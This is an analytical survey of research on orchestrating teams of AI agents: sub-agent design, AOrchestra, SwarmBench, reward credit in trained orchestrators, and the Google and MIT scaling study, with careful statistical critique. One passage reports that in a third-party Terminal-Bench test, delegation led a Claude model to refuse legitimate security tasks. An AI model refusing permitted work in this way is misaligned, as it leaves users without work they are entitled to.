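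Anthropic's demonstration is more modest than the BrowseComp figure but easier to inspect. In *Coordinator pattern*, Abrams (2026) asked a team and a single Fable 5 agent for the entrance fees and reservation rules of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, with every fact checked against official pages. The team was about 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster. Token use varied from run to run, so Abrams warns against relying on any single ratio.

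The result also depends on how much checking the single agent had to do. When it could decide this for itself, it read one source per fact and cost less than the team. Abrams therefore told it to verify each fact from two sources and audit its answer. The workers were told only to be thorough and to cross-check. The single agent and the team then read about the same amount, which supports the comparison, but the team is cheaper only for a user who wants that much checking.

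Both sides also made the same mistake. They listed the ten parks from the model's memory and put Kings Canyon tenth instead of Great Smoky Mountains. The workers then verified the fee and the rules for the wrong park. Checking each subtask can't catch an error in how the orchestrator divided the question, and Abrams suggests assigning a worker to check the list too.

Delegation went worse in a test outside Anthropic, in which a writer for the software company Quesma connected four Claude models and ran them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve by typing commands. Delegation led Claude Opus to refuse legitimate security tasks. The orchestrator also sometimes skipped an optional review step, and the unreviewed work succeeded half as often as the reviewed work. The missing review may not explain the whole difference, because the agents may have skipped it on harder tasks.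 The tasks also involve much more doing than reading, so they suit cheap workers less well than BrowseComp does.

Anthropic offers the reverse arrangement for such work, in which the cheap model does the job and consults the strong one when it needs guidance. The Decoder reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, this arrangement achieved 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost, with about one consultation per task. Martin's experiments suggest that the timing of the advice matters. In an optimisation task, Fable 5's initial ranking of ideas was negatively correlated with what later worked, and most of the benefit came from its advice at checkpoints during the task. If this holds more widely, an orchestrator that plans only once, at the start, uses its best model when the least information is available.

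### Folding sub-agents into one agent

By October 2026, Anthropic was advising many business customers to remove sub-agents they had built. Its *Building agents* (2026) recommends merging routers, planners and subject specialists into a single agent with "skills", packages of instructions that the agent loads only when it needs them. In comparisons across several companies, this design often produced better results than either a team of sub-agents or one agent with all its instructions in a single prompt, and it was often cheaper and faster.

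One company's customer service agent contained a dozen specialised sub-agents. The company struggled to keep the agent's tone consistent, and the handoffs made customers wait. Other companies proposed a request classifier, a fixed series of reasoning steps, separate branches for different types of customer, and an orchestrator on top. Anthropic usually replied that newer models no longer need most of this structure, and that one clear prompt, four or five simple tools for fetching data, and firm checks on the output would cover most cases. Anthropic suspects that many of these designs copied the company's organisation chart, with an agent for every department.

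Anthropic keeps sub-agents for three situations:

- A single agent gets measurably worse as its context window fills up.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh window that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic was testing its own products, it doesn't name the customers, and it says "frequently" and "often" instead of giving scores or the number of companies. The customers may also be unrepresentative, since a company whose sub-agents work well has little reason to ask for help. However, the advice runs against Anthropic's immediate interest in selling more tokens, and it agrees with what Cognition, a buyer of tokens, had argued.

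Anthropic still cites its research system as a good use of sub-agents. *Multiagent orchestration*, its current guide for developers, describes a newer method in which an agent writes a program that runs many other agents in the background. In the guide's example, an agent reviews one or two contracts itself and starts such a program only for a larger number. The sub-agents can't create their own sub-agents, so there is only one level of them.

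For the insurer, the advice suggests using one agent to read the documents, check the policy, estimate the loss and write the letter. It would not have to pass an ambiguous date to another agent, and it would still have a record of excluding the tap. It could still misread the form, and every later step would then rely on that mistake. The only sub-agent worth keeping is probably a verifier that recalculates the offer from the original documents before the letter is sent.

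## AOrchestra and SwarmBench: creating sub-agents on demand and scoring the orchestrator

Anthropic's advice to remove sub-agents was mainly about specialists that a developer had designed in advance, but an orchestrator can also create a specialist when a task calls for one. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system that works this way. Its orchestrator does none of the task work itself. It can only delegate a subtask to a newly created sub-agent or finish with an answer.

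To create a sub-agent, the orchestrator fills in four fields. The instruction gives the goal and what counts as success. The context contains findings from earlier attempts, the tools determine what the sub-agent can do, and the model is the language model that runs it. The sub-agent works for up to 50 steps and returns its result along with any files and error messages. Another model then reads the trace and summarises what is done and what is still missing. The orchestrator has ten turns, so it can delegate up to nine times and still have one left to answer.

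### From a question to a sub-agent

One GAIA question concerns a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, named after that year's Chinese zodiac animal. It asks how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" on display have a visible hand. On its second turn, the orchestrator created a sub-agent from these fields, shortened here:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Find the set of twelve figures shown in "Celebrating the Year of the Ram" and its catalogue numbers, then count the figures with a hand visible outside the sleeves |
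| Context | Try the numbers starting with 02.18.730. Do not use 1975.1.784 to 795, which are unrelated drawings |
| Tools | Left empty |
| Model | "model_1", which was Gemini 3 Flash |

The warning is there because the orchestrator had guessed the wrong catalogue numbers from memory on its first turn, and the first sub-agent had reported that they belonged to other works. The fifth sub-agent ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's hands are hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator added this to the next sub-agent's context. By the seventh turn the orchestrator had a description in which the other eleven figures all hold objects. It sent three more sub-agents to check, then gave the correct answer, 11. The run cost $3.06, about four times the average for a GAIA task.

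The log also shows that this run used little of the design. The orchestrator left the optional tools field empty all nine times, and it named the same model each time because only one was available in the main tests. The sub-agents therefore differed only in their instructions and context, and the last three had nearly the same instructions.

### What AOrchestra gains and where the gains come from

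Ruan and colleagues compared AOrchestra with several existing agent programs on GAIA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to repair reported faults in real software. The scores below all come from runs with Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | AOrchestra | Best rival | Best rival given three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | 80.0% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 70 of 89 | 52.9% | 34.3% | 51.4% |
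| SWE-bench Verified | 100 of 500 | 82.0% | 64.0% | 85.0% |

The last column matters because AOrchestra can start over several times within a single run. When a rival system gets three tries and needs only one success, it nearly matches AOrchestra on Terminal-Bench and beats it on SWE-bench Verified. This comparison favours the rivals, since the benchmark's tests identify their successful try, while AOrchestra has to recognise its own success. Even so, repeated attempts probably explain a good part of AOrchestra's lead on the two programming benchmarks, while its lead on GAIA holds up better.

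AOrchestra's advantage also depends on the model. With DeepSeek V3.2, it solved 76% of the SWE-bench tasks, while mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler program, solved 84%. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran AOrchestra with a different set of models in *Uno-Orchestra*, and it scored 69.4% on GAIA, 40.6% on Terminal-Bench and 61.7% on SWE-bench. The extra accuracy is also expensive, since AOrchestra's 80.0% on GAIA cost $0.79 per task, while a single Gemini 3 Flash agent scored 49.1% at $0.07.

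To find out whether the context field helps, Ruan and colleagues ran 50 GAIA questions in three ways: with context chosen by the orchestrator, with no context, and with the orchestrator's entire history. They report overall scores of 96%, 86% and 84%, but their scores for each difficulty level correspond to 46, 42 and 42 correct answers, or 92%, 84% and 84%. A lead of four questions is weak evidence that choosing the context helps. The full history did no better than no context, which is interesting because Walden Yan of Cognition had argued that agents should share their full traces.

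Two further experiments tried to improve the orchestrator. In one, the small model Qwen3-8B replaced Gemini as orchestrator, with Gemini still running the sub-agents, and scored 57.0% on GAIA. Ruan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B (trained it further) on 2,000 recorded runs that Gemini had orchestrated, and its score rose to 68.5%. Some of the improvement came from making more attempts, which increased by 56%. The cost per task also rose, from $0.36 to $0.68.

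The other experiment tested cost-aware routing. The orchestrator could choose among several models for its sub-agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds, based on the scores and costs of a few runs. This raised accuracy on GAIA from 72.1% to 75.2%, or five more questions, and cut the average cost from $0.70 to $0.57. However, using Gemini 3 Flash for every sub-agent scored higher, and using DeepSeek V3.2 for every sub-agent scored 67.9% at $0.14. A developer who wants to save money may do better by picking one cheap model than by tuning an orchestrator to choose among several.

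### Training an orchestrator by trial and error

Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) that models trained to coordinate agents would replace hand-written coordination rules. Fine-tuning on recorded runs only partly achieves this, because the model learns to copy another orchestrator's decisions. In reinforcement learning, the orchestrator tries its own decisions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat decisions that led to high rewards.

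Uno-Orchestra trains a small orchestrator in this way, after a first round of fine-tuning on 61,201 recorded runs. On each turn, the orchestrator either answers directly or splits the task and assigns every subtask a model and a type of action, such as running code. Cui and colleagues calculate the reward for a run as

R = b × [(1 − α) + α × (1 − c)] + (1 − b) × S

Here b is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is 0.1. S is a bonus of at most 0.1 for a well-formed plan. A correct answer therefore scores between 0.9 and 1, depending on its cost, and a wrong one scores no more than 0.1, however low its cost.

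This reward arrives only at the end of a run, which makes it hard to credit individual decisions. Suppose the insurer's orchestrator sends the plumber's quote to a weak model, which reads €4,000 as €400. A later check catches the mistake, a stronger model rereads the quote, and the letter offers the correct €4,300. The run earns nearly the full reward. If all its decisions share that reward equally, training encourages the poor routing choice as much as the check that caught the mistake. In another run, a good routing choice goes unrewarded because the letter writer forgot the deductible. These misplaced rewards average out over many runs, but it takes more runs when each one contains more decisions.

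Cui and colleagues credit each turn with a share of the final reward, which is smaller for earlier turns, plus small bonuses, such as for a valid format or a repair. Training then compares this credit with that of similar turns in other attempts at the same question. This method is a rule of thumb, since an early choice can matter more than anything after it, and the attempts may already have differed before the turn being scored.

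In *E³-Orch*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) deal with that second problem by branching. Their orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks for it, has them carried out, and then sets the next goal. During training, the system goes back to a decision in a finished run, keeps everything before it, substitutes an alternative and reruns everything after it. For the insurer, one branch would send the quote to the weak model and another to the strong one, with the same claim and earlier steps. Any difference in the results comes from that choice or from chance in the later steps.

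To allow for chance, E³-Orch rewards a decision according to how strong the evidence is that it does better than one that never succeeds. If k of the n runs that follow a decision succeed, the reward is

R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. One success in one run gives 0.83 and four in four give 0.996, whereas a plain average would give 1 in both cases. The formula has an odd consequence: two successes in four runs give 0.92, so a decision that works half the time can outrank one that succeeded in its only trial. It still worked better than the plain average, which lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Two separate rewards cover the cost of a decision compared with its alternatives and whether the plan could be executed at all.

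The two projects' results differ somewhat on how much precise credit matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced branching with independent runs, scores fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points. In Uno-Orchestra, training with one reward for the whole run had already raised the average over 13 benchmarks from 61.3% to 74.5%. Branching brought it to 76.0% and credit for each turn to 77.0%. The last step mostly saved money, cutting the cost per question from $0.17 to $0.10. Precise credit may matter less in Uno-Orchestra because its runs have at most eight turns, which leaves fewer decisions to confuse with one another.

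A trained orchestrator can also learn to choose workers for the wrong reasons. Cui and colleagues hid the names of the models behind labels such as "Worker 1". When they left the names visible, accuracy rose by less than a point in each subject area, but the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82, apparently because the orchestrator had learned to choose models with well-known names.

Wu and Lu (2026) point out in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* that a failed run also leaves it unclear whether the orchestrator divided the task badly or divided it well but gave one worker a hard subtask that needed several. They have the orchestrator divide the task and assign workers in separate decisions, so that training can compare different ways of handling the same subtasks. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) adds feedback from the sub-agents to the final reward, which gives the orchestrator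 something to learn from before the run ends.

### SwarmBench: scoring the orchestrator's own work

Testers can't tell from a final score which part of the orchestrator's job went wrong. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tries to isolate that job. It has eight tasks with 50 samples each. The orchestrator can't use tools or answer on its own, and the system hides part of the material from it, so it has to work through sub-agents. It creates these from a pool of six smaller models and can run them in parallel.

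The table shows the strongest and weakest of the ten orchestrators tested. The scores run from 0 to 100 but measure different things, such as the share of correct answers or the value of the treasure brought home.

| Task | Skill it mainly tests | What the team has to do | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-30b-a3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Decomposition | Solve competition problems | 82.97 | 69.00 |
| Batch Download | Decomposition | Find and save the right versions of about 11 files | 87.84 | 21.70 |
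| Multi-Text Understanding | Decomposition | Answer questions about more than 24 documents | 48.82 | 21.56 |
| Multi-Perspective Analysis | Delegation | Review a scientific paper | 77.17 | 50.71 |
| Root Cause Analysis | Delegation | Find out why a software system failed | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| Treasure Hunt | Delegation | Explore a hidden map and bring back chests | 10.33 | 0.00 |
| Long-Text Generation | Aggregation | Write a survey article from several papers | 48.19 | 26.93 |
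| Wide Search | Aggregation | Fill in a large table from the web | 38.67 | 11.32 |
| Average | | | 50.49 | 25.15 |

GPT-5.4 had the best score on six tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second on average, with 43.51, and had the best score on the other two. Relative performance varied considerably by task. For example, Qwen3-30b-a3b, which came last overall, beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MATH by nine points.

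Every system almost completely failed at root cause analysis, in which the team has to work from logs, performance measurements and records of requests. No orchestrator running sub-agents in parallel scored above 10. The orchestrators weren't solely to blame, because the six models in the pool scored between 0 and 3.19 on their own, and even an excellent orchestrator can't do much with sub-agents that misread the evidence. Gao and colleagues also tested AOrchestra, which creates its sub-agents one after another. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, it scored 10.71, so running sub-agents in parallel made no real difference on this task. Parallel running helped more on Multi-Text Understanding, where the parallel team scored 48.82 and AOrchestra scored 36.03.

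A language model reads the trace and marks the orchestrator from 0 to 100 on each of three skills, decomposition, delegation and aggregation, whether or not the final answer was right. To get a high mark for aggregation, the orchestrator has to compare the sub-agents' reports, use evidence to settle contradictions, and change course when the evidence goes against its first guess. Aggregation received the lowest marks overall, with the largest drops on Long-Text Generation and Wide Search and among weaker models.

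Gao and colleagues then tried to improve the orchestrators with notes from earlier runs, covering workflows, practical tips, and the strengths and weaknesses of each model in the pool. With these notes in its context, GPT-5.4 improved from 10.00 to 16.42 on Root Cause Analysis and from 48.19 to 54.65 on Long-Text Generation. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the test, since the notes came from runs on SwarmBench itself. Notes can also lower scores, as they did for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 19.05 on Wide Search without notes and 11.42 with notes from Multi-Text Understanding.

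### Why more agents need not save time

SwarmBench measures parallel work in two ways. The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at once, counting only the time when at least one is running. The parallelism gain is the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the time the run took. A gain of 3 means the same calls would have taken three times as long if run one after another.

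Suppose a storm brings the insurer 12 claims, and a sub-agent needs one minute to read each of them. The gain depends on how the orchestrator organises the work:

| Arrangement | Rate | Total of all calls | Actual time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sub-agent reads all 12 claims | 1 | 12 min | 12 min | 1.0 |
| Three sub-agents read four claims each | 3 | 12 min | 4 min | 3.0 |
| The same three, then the orchestrator spends 8 minutes reconciling their reports | 3 | 20 min | 12 min | 1.7 |
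| Three sub-agents each read all 12 claims | 3 | 36 min | 12 min | 3.0 |

The last two teams are no faster than the single sub-agent. In one, combining the reports takes up the time saved on reading. In the other, the sub-agents repeat each other's work, yet the gain is still 3. The measure compares a run with the same calls made one after another, not with a sensible single agent, so a high gain can be a sign of waste.

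A higher parallelism rate did not always bring a higher gain. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of the ten orchestrators, but its gain was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to waiting and repeated work, though their measure of gain reflects only the waiting.

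### How far to trust the scores

One person marked 50 runs of each task for the three skills, and Gao and colleagues compared these marks with the model judge's. The correlation, which is 1 for marks that rise and fall together perfectly and 0 for unrelated marks, was 0.79 for decomposition, 0.77 for delegation and 0.73 for aggregation. That is good enough to tell strong orchestrators from weak ones, but it doesn't establish that aggregation is the weakest skill. If the judge took 15 points off every aggregation mark, the correlation would stay at 0.73 and aggregation would look worse than it is. Checking this would require the person's average mark for each skill, but the paper gives only correlations. Because only one person marked the runs, it's also unclear how closely two people would have agreed.

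The repeatability figures look too good. Claude Haiku 4.5 reportedly averaged 44.00 on MATH over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9. But each run has 50 problems, each marked right or wrong, so scores move in steps of two points. Five such scores averaging 44 must be identical or have a standard deviation of at least 1.26. GPT-5.4's 82.97 isn't a possible score on 50 problems either. Perhaps some runs failed and were left out of the averages. Differences of a few points between orchestrators are best ignored.

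The best single model, GPT-5 mini, averaged 24.41, less than half of GPT-5.4's score as an orchestrator. This difference combines the benefit of teamwork with the benefit of adding a much stronger model, because GPT-5.4 was not tested alone. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both roles, scoring 33.05 as an orchestrator and 23.76 alone.

In a fairer test, Haiku could keep revising its work alone until it had spent as much as the team. On Long-Text Generation it scored 26.19 alone, 31.25 alone with the larger budget, and 40.50 as orchestrator, so the budget explains about a third of the improvement. Anthropic's report on its research system had left open whether teams do better only because they spend more. Here the team has an advantage beyond its spending, at least on some tasks. On Root Cause Analysis, however, Haiku did slightly better alone, even on the normal budget. The team could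 also draw on five other models, so some of its advantage may come from them rather than from dividing the work.

Delegation seems less useful for some newer models. In October 2026, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 166 office and research tasks. Each model worked both alone and with sub-agents, and the orchestrator could still do the work itself. With sub-agents, most of the open models, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded more often and worked more efficiently, but cost more. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 cost more and did worse with sub-agents. All eight models ran in Kimi Code, a program made by the developer of one of the open models, which may suit some models better than others. Still, the result agrees with Anthropic's advice to its customers that a strong model often needs fewer sub-agents.

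Ding and colleagues also measured whether the orchestrators delegated at the right times. They judged that sub-agents would help on 89 of the tasks and weren't needed on the other 77. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 on which the orchestrator used no sub-agents, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which it used some. SwarmBench can't measure either rate, because its orchestrators have no choice about whether to delegate. But Ding and colleagues favoured running work in parallel wherever possible when they sorted the tasks, so a model that quickly finished one of the 89 by itself would still count as under-delegating.

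## The Google and MIT comparison of five ways to organise agents

Sub-agents helped in Anthropic's web research and hurt two strong models in MS-Eval, but those tests used different tasks, models and software, so it's hard to say what made the difference. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and MIT tried to change only the model and the way the agents are organised. The latest version of the paper (April 2026) covers 260 configurations, each combining one of five structures with one of six benchmarks and a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

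The single agent does everything in one loop. In the independent structure, three agents work without seeing one another's output, and a final step merges their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator and three sub-agents. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer. The hybrid structure also has an orchestrator, but its sub-agents can exchange some messages directly.

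### What the study held equal

All five structures got the same task prompts, the same tools and the same rules for cutting off long text. Kim and colleagues also report matching the computing budget, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Yet they give centralised teams a coordination overhead of 285%, which they calculate from turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns × 100%

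A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average, 20.5 more than a single agent's 7.2, which is an overhead of 285%. The two can still have the same token budget if the team's turns are shorter. A budget of 4,800 tokens is 667 per turn over 7.2 turns, but 173 per turn over 27.7.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the budgets weren't equal. The single agent could take at most 10 iterations per task, while the three sub-agents of a centralised team could each take three in up to five rounds, or 45 in all, not counting the orchestrator's own. The single agent also achieved 3.1 times as much success per 1,000 tokens as the centralised team. Their success rates were almost the same, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens, which is roughly what Anthropic found for its own teams. Perhaps the matched budget covers only reasoning and leaves out messages and the text each agent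 has to read.

### Efficiency and two kinds of error amplification

Coordination efficiency is the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. The centralised team has a success rate of 0.463 and takes 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent, so its efficiency is 0.463 / (27.7 / 7.2), or 0.120. The single agent's efficiency is 0.466.

| Structure | Success rate | Turns | Overhead | Efficiency | Trace-level error amplification |
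|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 0.466 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0.234 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.132 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.120 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.074 | 5.1 |

These values come from the first four benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues carried them over unchanged to the two they added later.

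Error amplification has two meanings in the study. At the task level, it compares how often the team and the single agent fail:

task-level amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

On Finance Agent, a benchmark of financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%. The teams' failure rate was therefore 36.9%, about 0.57 times the single agents' rate of 65.1%. On PlanCraft, which sets crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, the teams succeeded 28.2% of the time and single agents 56.8%. The teams' failure rate there was 71.8%, about 1.66 times the single agents' rate of 43.2%.

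The study's best-known comparison, 17.2 for independent teams against 4.4 for centralised ones, uses the trace-level measure, which comes from an analysis of the tokens in the run records. These numbers can't be ratios of failure rates. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a task-level amplification of only 1.87. The independent team's task-level figure was 1.18.

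A third measure in the paper is the rate of factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents could check one another made 22.7% fewer. By the trace-level measure, however, every kind of team is worse than a single agent. That measure may be useful for ranking the structures, but its figure of 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers.

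### Parallel research and sequential crafting

The table gives average success rates in per cent. For the last two benchmarks, each figure is the average of nine models' scores.

| Benchmark | What the agents do | Tasks | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answer an analyst's questions | 50 | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combine facts from several websites | 100 | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
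| Workbench | Handle email, calendars and customer records | 100 | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in Minecraft | 100 | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 20 | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Terminal-Bench | Solve tasks by typing commands | 20 | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |

Two traces help explain the largest differences. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) identifies three largely separate lines of work in the finance trace: news and regulation, company filings, and the effects on operations. Three sub-agents could investigate these in parallel and leave the orchestrator to combine their findings.

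In PlanCraft, every action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. To make a wooden pickaxe, for example, a player turns logs into planks, turns some of the planks into sticks, and then combines three planks with two sticks. A single agent with the inventory in its context can carry out these steps in order. Agents in a team have to pass the current inventory to each other, and one with an outdated version may try to use planks that another agent has already turned into sticks. In the trace, a centralised team split a similar job into unnecessary parts, which added messages but no new information.

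Banu illustrates the overhead with a three-step software repair. At 100 tokens per step, one agent needs 300. If three agents do one step each, there are two handoffs, and each uses 25 tokens for the message and 20 to work out what it omitted. The total rises to 390, with no benefit unless one of the agents can do or see something the others can't.

The insurer's single claim resembles the crafting task, while a batch of separate claims after a storm would be closer to the finance case.

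Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, but it doesn't capture this difference. Finance Agent and PlanCraft score almost the same, at 0.407 and 0.419. The score also depends partly on how badly teams did on the benchmark, so using it to explain why they did badly is circular. The results seem to depend on whether the task divides into independent parts, which the study doesn't measure separately.

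Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audits nine comparisons of single agents and teams and classes the budgets in the Google and MIT comparison as only approximately matched. He proposes that a team's gain should count only if the baseline used at least as many resources as the team. A gain can be ruled out if the baseline used no more than the team. By this rule, the single agent's win on PlanCraft stands because it used fewer turns and tokens than the team. The team's win on Finance Agent is less secure. Finance Agent questions take a human expert 15 to 30 minutes, so a limit of 10 iterations may have stopped the single agent before it finished.

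Some evidence suggests that extra computation explains part of such gains. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. With equal budgets of thinking tokens, the single agents matched or beat the teams, except when their ability to use the text in their context was sufficiently impaired. Rerunning Finance Agent with a limit of about 45 iterations for the single agent would show whether the same holds there.

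### The 45% threshold

The study's main practical rule is that teams of agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues say this is because a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead.

The 45% threshold comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the results, which predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several other variables. In an earlier version with four benchmarks, the benefit of more agents fell to zero where the single agent's score was 0.154 standard deviations above average. The average was 46.6%, which would put the threshold slightly above that rather than at 45%. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it shows that the rule is approximate.

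The benchmark averages only partly fit the 45% threshold. Single agents scored below it on three benchmarks. Compared with them, centralised teams scored 28 points higher on Finance Agent, showed no gain on BrowseComp-Plus, and scored almost seven points lower on Terminal-Bench. Where single agents scored above the threshold, teams did much worse on PlanCraft and slightly worse on SWE-bench Verified, but decentralised teams scored more than three points higher on Workbench.

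Kim and colleagues tested the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and report that it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 cases. Their detailed results list 18 cases, with nine models on each benchmark. Comparing each single agent with the best of its four teams gives 17 correct predictions out of 18, which is also 94%. This is a generous test, because the four teams have four chances to beat the single agent by luck.

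The insurer would have to choose one structure in advance. For the centralised structure, the 45% threshold correctly predicts whether the team does better than the single agent in 14 of the 18 cases. The team did worse in all nine cases where the single agent scored 45% or more, but better in only five of the nine where the single agent scored below 45%. The threshold is therefore more useful for ruling out a team than for justifying one.

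Even this pattern is partly due to chance. Each system attempted only 20 tasks, so a score typically has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A single agent that scores unusually low has probably had some bad luck, so almost any second system will look better. The reverse is true of a single agent that scores unusually high. Repeating the single-agent runs a few times would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

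A related problem is that the regression's 260 results aren't independent, since they come from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the significance tests, allowing for similarities among results from the same benchmark. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, is below 0.05.

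| Effect in the regression | Original p-value | Allowing for shared benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent's score predicts success | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Single agent's score changes the effect of adding agents | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Trace-level errors matter more when the single agent's score is high | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Number of tools changes the effect of efficiency | 0.002 | 0.205 |

They call the threshold their most robust finding because the first effect remains significant. But this effect means only that systems in general do well where single agents do well. The threshold depends on the second effect, which doesn't pass the stricter test. The third effect offers some indirect support, because it implies that error-prone structures lose more where single agents are strong.

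The earlier version of the paper called the regression "the first universal equation for agentic systems". The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

It's also unclear how far the rule applies to agents that deal with a user while they work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the experiments behind such scaling principles have involved no user. It concludes that anyone proposing a team of agents for this kind of work should have to show that it beats a single agent. The Terminal-Bench results are also a reason for caution, since a low single-agent score there didn't mean that an orchestrator would help.

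### The penalty on tasks with many tools

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams do worse when a task involves many tools. They attribute this to dividing a fixed budget, which leaves each agent with too few tokens to plan a long series of tool calls.

The evidence for this is weak. The fourth effect in the table of p-values loses significance because the number of tools varies only between benchmarks, so the study effectively has six observations of it. The scores don't show an obvious penalty either. Workbench has 16 tools, the most of any benchmark, and its centralised teams came within a point of the single agent. PlanCraft, with only four tools, had the largest losses. The order of the steps seems to have mattered much more than the number of tools.

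### Predicting the best structure

The regression's cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out when fitting it. The figure was 0.513 in the version with four benchmarks, so adding two more made the regression noticeably less accurate. Yet Kim and colleagues report that it picks the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations.

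Both can be true because choosing a structure only requires ranking the options correctly. If the equation predicts 30% for a single agent and 40% for a team, and the real scores are 50% and 60%, both predictions are 20 points too low, but the team is still the right choice.

Writing for Google in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) said that the equation identifies the best structure for "87% of unseen tasks". This figure is easy to misread, because the held-out configurations were new combinations of model and structure on benchmarks that the equation had already been fitted to. The equation is less helpful to a developer with a new kind of task, as the paper acknowledges that it predicts scores poorly for a benchmark it was not fitted to.

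The paper compares the 87% with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a regression based on the model's ability alone. A rule that always picks the structure with the best average score on each benchmark would be a more demanding comparison. Without any equation, it would choose a centralised team for Finance Agent and a single agent for PlanCraft.

Kim and colleagues also tested their equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus, which the equation had already covered with older models. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, at 56%. Hybrid teams actually scored between 39% and 44%, and centralised or decentralised teams did better with each model.

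The same test partly supported the threshold. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team, while the two Gemini models rose from 36% to 50% and from 34% to 48%. Newer models have replaced all of these. If the threshold holds for them, single agents should exceed it on more and more tasks, which would fit the poor results that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 had with sub-agents.

Thirteen of the teams mixed stronger and weaker models, which makes them relevant to Anthropic's advice to save money by using a strong orchestrator with cheap workers. In each of three pairs, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents scored two to five points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak sub-agents. On 100 tasks, differences this small could easily be chance. The larger finding is that centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than centralised teams made up entirely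 of the stronger model.

### How much one run can show

In the version with 180 configurations, giving every system one attempt at every task would have taken 15,750 runs. The paper reports 14,742, so there was little or no repetition.

*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) shows why runs need to be repeated. It compares 54 pairs of runs by teams of programming agents, with the same prompts and model in each pair. The two runs agreed closely when the task determined how the agents had to coordinate, but could differ considerably when the agents had to work this out themselves. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) estimates that the scores of equivalent systems can differ by up to about 15 percentage points on a customer service benchmark.

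Averaging over nine models removes much of this noise. Each structure's average on Finance Agent comes from about 450 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain either a 28-point gain there or the losses on PlanCraft. The three-point gain of decentralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus could well disappear in a second run.

### A bound on error amplification

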